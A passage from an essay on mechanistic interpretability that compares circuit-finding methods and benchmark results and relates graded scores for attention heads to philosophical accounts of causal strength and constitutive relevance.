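Patching each connection measures its individual effect exactly, but it ranked connections poorly in Qwen and worse than random in the network with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that they used fewer examples for this slow method. Another possible reason is that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together, which is also why single ablations can miss backup heads. But a method that considers many connections at once didn't perform best either.

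Rankings of whole heads and layers did much worse than rankings of connections. On GPT-2, the small-steps approximation had a distance of 0.27 when it ranked heads and layers and 0.03 when it ranked connections. Including a head means including all its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of heads reaches any given size sooner.

Combining many cut-offs also means choosing how to weight them. Because the scores are areas, circuits containing between 20% and 100% of the connections get 80% of the weight. Suppose one ranking recovers the whole behaviour with 1% of the connections and another needs 5%, and neither recovers anything at the smaller sizes tested. Their distances are about 0.01 and 0.03, a tiny gap for a fivefold difference in size. Giving each doubling of circuit size equal weight would make them 0.28 and 0.50. Someone who cares mainly about short explanations therefore needs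 the curve as well as the area.

The distance score can also penalise a correct ranking. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method may rightly give a harmful component a large negative score. If the researcher ranks components by the absolute value of their scores, that component enters the circuit early and lowers faithfulness, so the method gets a worse distance score even though it identified the component correctly.

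### New entries in the benchmark

A shared task later in 2025 invited other teams to compete on the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), entrants could submit one set of importance scores instead of nine separate lists of members, one for each circuit size. The organisers then made the circuits from the scores by taking the top components at each size.

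Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from four existing methods, which raised the performance score on GPT-2's name task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the small-steps approximation, while the distance stayed at 0.03. Performance scores can exceed 1 because a circuit without the components that work against the right answer can favor that answer more strongly than the whole model does.

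Another team used stability by recalculating each connection's score on resampled data and dropping connections whose score kept changing sign. They also balanced positive scores against large ones of either sign, and chose connections jointly instead of adding them one by one. Their distance was 0.02 on GPT-2's name task, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14 for the small-steps approximation. Since the team changed three things together, these results don't show how much the stability filter contributed. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score they used.

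Choosing connections jointly can find circuits that no single ranking can produce, however good its scores. Circuits taken from one ranking are nested, so every small circuit is part of every larger one, but the best circuits of different sizes may not be. Suppose component A recovers half of a behaviour on its own, while B and C recover none of it separately and all of it together. The best circuit with one component is A and the best with two is B and C, and no ranking of the three can produce both.

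### Eighty-five circuits for one behaviour

There may also be many equally good circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time.

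For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

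Some of these circuits probably differ only in parts that do nothing, since the test didn't require a circuit to be as small as possible. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

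A ranking avoids having to choose among the 85 lists, because each component gets one score once the researcher has fixed the effect, the distribution and the measure. But very different arrangements can produce the same scores. For example, two heads, A and B, might both be on for the same text in two networks. In one network either head is enough for the right answer, while in the other both are necessary.

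| | Either head is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that give the right answer | A; B; A and B | A and B |
| Specificity of each head, if an experimenter sets both at random | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Share of minimal circuits that contain each head | 1/2 | 1 |

The heads tie on specificity in both networks, although they can replace each other in only one. The measure in the last row distinguishes the two cases. It is adapted from one that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed for causes in general. Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, describes their measure as the proportion of possible routes to an effect that include a given cause. Here a route is a minimal circuit, meaning one that stops working if any member is removed.

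Counting in this way makes use of the existence of many circuits, which might otherwise seem a problem, but it requires a list of the minimal circuits, which nobody can compile for a large model. Nam and colleagues' repeated fits offer a rough substitute, because a head that helps in half of the fits may belong to about half of the head sets that the procedure can find. Neither method reduces the number of interpretations, because a score for how much a neuron matters does not show whether the neuron works as an "and" gate or an "or" gate.

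### Can one event be more of a cause than another?

Baron and colleagues also object to the idea of degrees of causation between particular events. They deny that one event can be more of a cause of a particular outcome than another, though they accept that general causes can differ in strength, as when smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease in a population than obesity is.

Their main argument is that other quantities already explain what degrees of causation are supposed to explain. Suppose two people each pour ten litres of poison into a lake, but nearly all of the second person's poison evaporates first. The first person caused more pollution, which is enough to explain why they deserve more blame, without adding that they were "more of a cause" of the pollution.

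The title of their paper supplies another example. One author might have had the idea without which there would be no paper, another might have put in the most hours, and a third might have written most of the words. If someone asks who contributed most, it is sensible to ask which kind of contribution they mean.

Sprenger is on their list of philosophers who treat causation as a matter of degree. In *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2017), Sprenger derives a measure from general requirements. Causal strength should depend only on how probable the effect is with the cause and without it. It should never decrease as the effect becomes more probable with the cause, or increase as the effect becomes more probable without it. Many formulas meet these requirements, including the difference and the ratio of the two probabilities, so a further requirement is needed to select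 one.

One candidate concerns chains. If C affects E only through X, the strength of C for E should be the product of the strengths of the two links. Up to changes of scale that preserve the order, Sprenger proves that only one measure then remains:

strength = p(E | do(C)) − p(E | do(not C)).

For example, suppose that switching on an early head raises the probability that a later head activates from 0.2 to 0.7, so the first link has a strength of 0.5. When the later head activates, it raises the probability of the right word from 0.3 to 0.9, so the second link has a strength of 0.6. Switching on the early head then raises the probability of the right word from 0.42 to 0.72. The difference is 0.30, the product of the two strengths.

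This is the effect score from a simple ablation, measured in probabilities. Many researchers, including Huang, instead measure the fall in log-probability, which ranks causes by the ratio of the two probabilities. Sprenger objects to ratios because irrelevant additions to the effect don't change them. Suppose ablating a head lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.8 to 0.4. The probability that the model outputs "Mary" and an unrelated fair coin lands heads then falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but the difference halves, as it should, because the head doesn't influence the coin. This supports using probabilities to compare the harm that ablation does to different tasks, at least if the aim is to measure how much difference a head makes.

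Sprenger's measure depends on a causal model and a background context. An assassin who poisons a king's wine scores about zero if a reliable colleague is waiting to shoot the king, just as an attention head with a working backup scores about zero under ablation. Sprenger leaves open whether the measure also suits assigning responsibility for a particular event, so he disagrees with Baron and colleagues less than their respective conclusions suggest.

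### Which claim does a head's score make?

A score averaged over many texts amounts to a general claim, such as "Ablating this head lowers the probability of the right name by 0.2 on sentences of this kind." This is like the claim about smoking and heart disease, and Baron and colleagues do not object to it.

A patching score for one text concerns a particular event. Northcott defines causal strength in such cases as the actual outcome minus the outcome under a stated alternative, with everything else unchanged. A researcher can calculate the alternative outcome exactly by rerunning the same text with one head patched, whereas a historian can only estimate how a revolution would have gone with a weaker middle class.

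Northcott calls the result a degree of causation. Baron and colleagues could accept the same number but describe it as the amount of the logit or probability that the head produced. For a single measure, this dispute doesn't change the experiment.

It matters more when heads interact, because it may then be impossible to say how much of the answer each head produced. Suppose each head's contribution is measured by removing that head alone. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, their contributions are 0 and 0, although the pair contributes 1. If both heads are necessary, their contributions are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, although the pair still contributes only 1.

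For effects that can't be divided among their causes, Baron and colleagues suggest using other graded notions directly, such as how necessary or how nearly sufficient a cause was. In a forest fire, oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway, but the lightning was closer to sufficient. Ablating a head tests whether it is necessary, and keeping it while ablating the others tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, whereas if both must work, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Reporting the two results separately is more informative than any average of them.

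### From mutual manipulability to causal betweenness

How strongly a part influences a behaviour still might not determine how fully it belongs to the mechanism. Craver's mutual manipulability test was supposed to establish membership, but its top-down half requires intervening on a whole behaviour. Anything that changes a behaviour also changes some of its parts directly, so the intervention cannot be ideal.

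In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel presents this as a dilemma. If experiments on wholes count as interventions, wholes cause changes in their own parts, and constitutive relevance becomes a kind of causation. If wholes and parts can't be related as cause and effect, the interventions the test requires are impossible. Krickel proposes looking for causal relations between a component and earlier or later stages of the behaviour, while treating constitutive relevance as non-causal.

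Craver and colleagues also divide the behaviour into stages. When someone taps a roundworm on the head, a touch-sensitive neuron fires and the worm backs away. The neuron belongs to the mechanism because it lies causally between the tap and the retreat. They propose that constitutive relevance is this causal betweenness. In a language model, an induction head lies causally between a repeated word in the text and the probability of the next word.

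Baumgartner and Casini reply that this turns finding the parts of a mechanism into ordinary causal research, so constitutive explanation loses what made it distinctive. That loss is serious for a theory of how levels of nature relate, but it matters little to interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know which components carry influence from the input to the output.

Their other objection matters more in practice. The experiments that Craver and colleagues recommend can all succeed even if no influence passes through the part. Suppose a head's output depends on whether a name is repeated only when the text is a story, and affects the next word only when the text is a letter. A researcher who varies the input in stories and ablates the head in letters will get a positive result both times, even though the head never passes information about a repeated name to the model's answer.

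Baumgartner and Casini recommend testing the whole route in one fixed context, and activation patching can do this. The researcher takes the head's output from a story with a repeated name and patches it into a matching story without one. The patch has no effect because, in stories, the next word doesn't depend on the head. In letters, the head's output is the same with or without a repeated name, so the patch changes nothing. The score is correctly 0 in both contexts.

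### Degrees of betweenness

Craver and colleagues write that an input may exert its effect "partly or wholly" through a component, which suggests a natural degree:

mediated share = change in the output when only the component changes / change in the output when the whole input changes.

Replacing the outputs of GPT-2's S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a sentence with the names' roles swapped moved the margin from 3.55 to −3.16. If swapping the roles in the text itself reverses the margin to −3.55, these heads mediate 6.71/7.10, or about 95%, of the swap's effect.

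Such shares don't divide a behaviour among its parts. If all the influence passes through one head and then another, each mediates 100% of it. Heads that make the right answer less likely can have negative shares, and a head may have a share close to zero if a backup can take over its work.

Some parts are also necessary without mediating anything. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling doesn't change the bracket, but the bicycle won't move without it. They count the bracket as part of the mechanism, but Baumgartner and Casini object that it can't be causally between the pedalling and the movement if the pedalling has no effect on it. Many networks have similar parts, such as learned constants that a layer adds regardless of the text. Removing one could ruin every answer, but its mediated share is always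 0, because no input changes it.

A mediated share therefore measures how much influence passes through a component, which is narrower than how far the component belongs to the mechanism. Baron and colleagues' argument about the lake also seems to apply here. If 95% of an effect passes through one group of heads and 5% through another, those percentages fully describe the difference between the groups, and there is no need to add that the second group is less a part of the mechanism.

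Baumgartner and Casini's own theory gives a yes-or-no answer. Roughly, a part belongs to a mechanism if it is in some minimal set of parts such that the behaviour can't be changed without also changing a member of the set. This has to remain true however many further causes researchers consider, so they can never conclusively prove it. Both of a person's kidneys count, because each belongs to some such set, even if not the same one. The size of an effect doesn't matter, so in a network where ablating nearly any head changes the output slightly, someone applying the theory would again have to decide which changes were too small to count.

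They also hold that a good constitutive explanation should list all the relevant parts and no others. If tiny effects count, that list would include nearly every head in the model and explain very little. A graded score allows a shorter explanation that states how much it omits. For instance, Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps 87% of the model's margin on the name task, and reporting that figure is more accurate than claiming that the other 118 heads are irrelevant.
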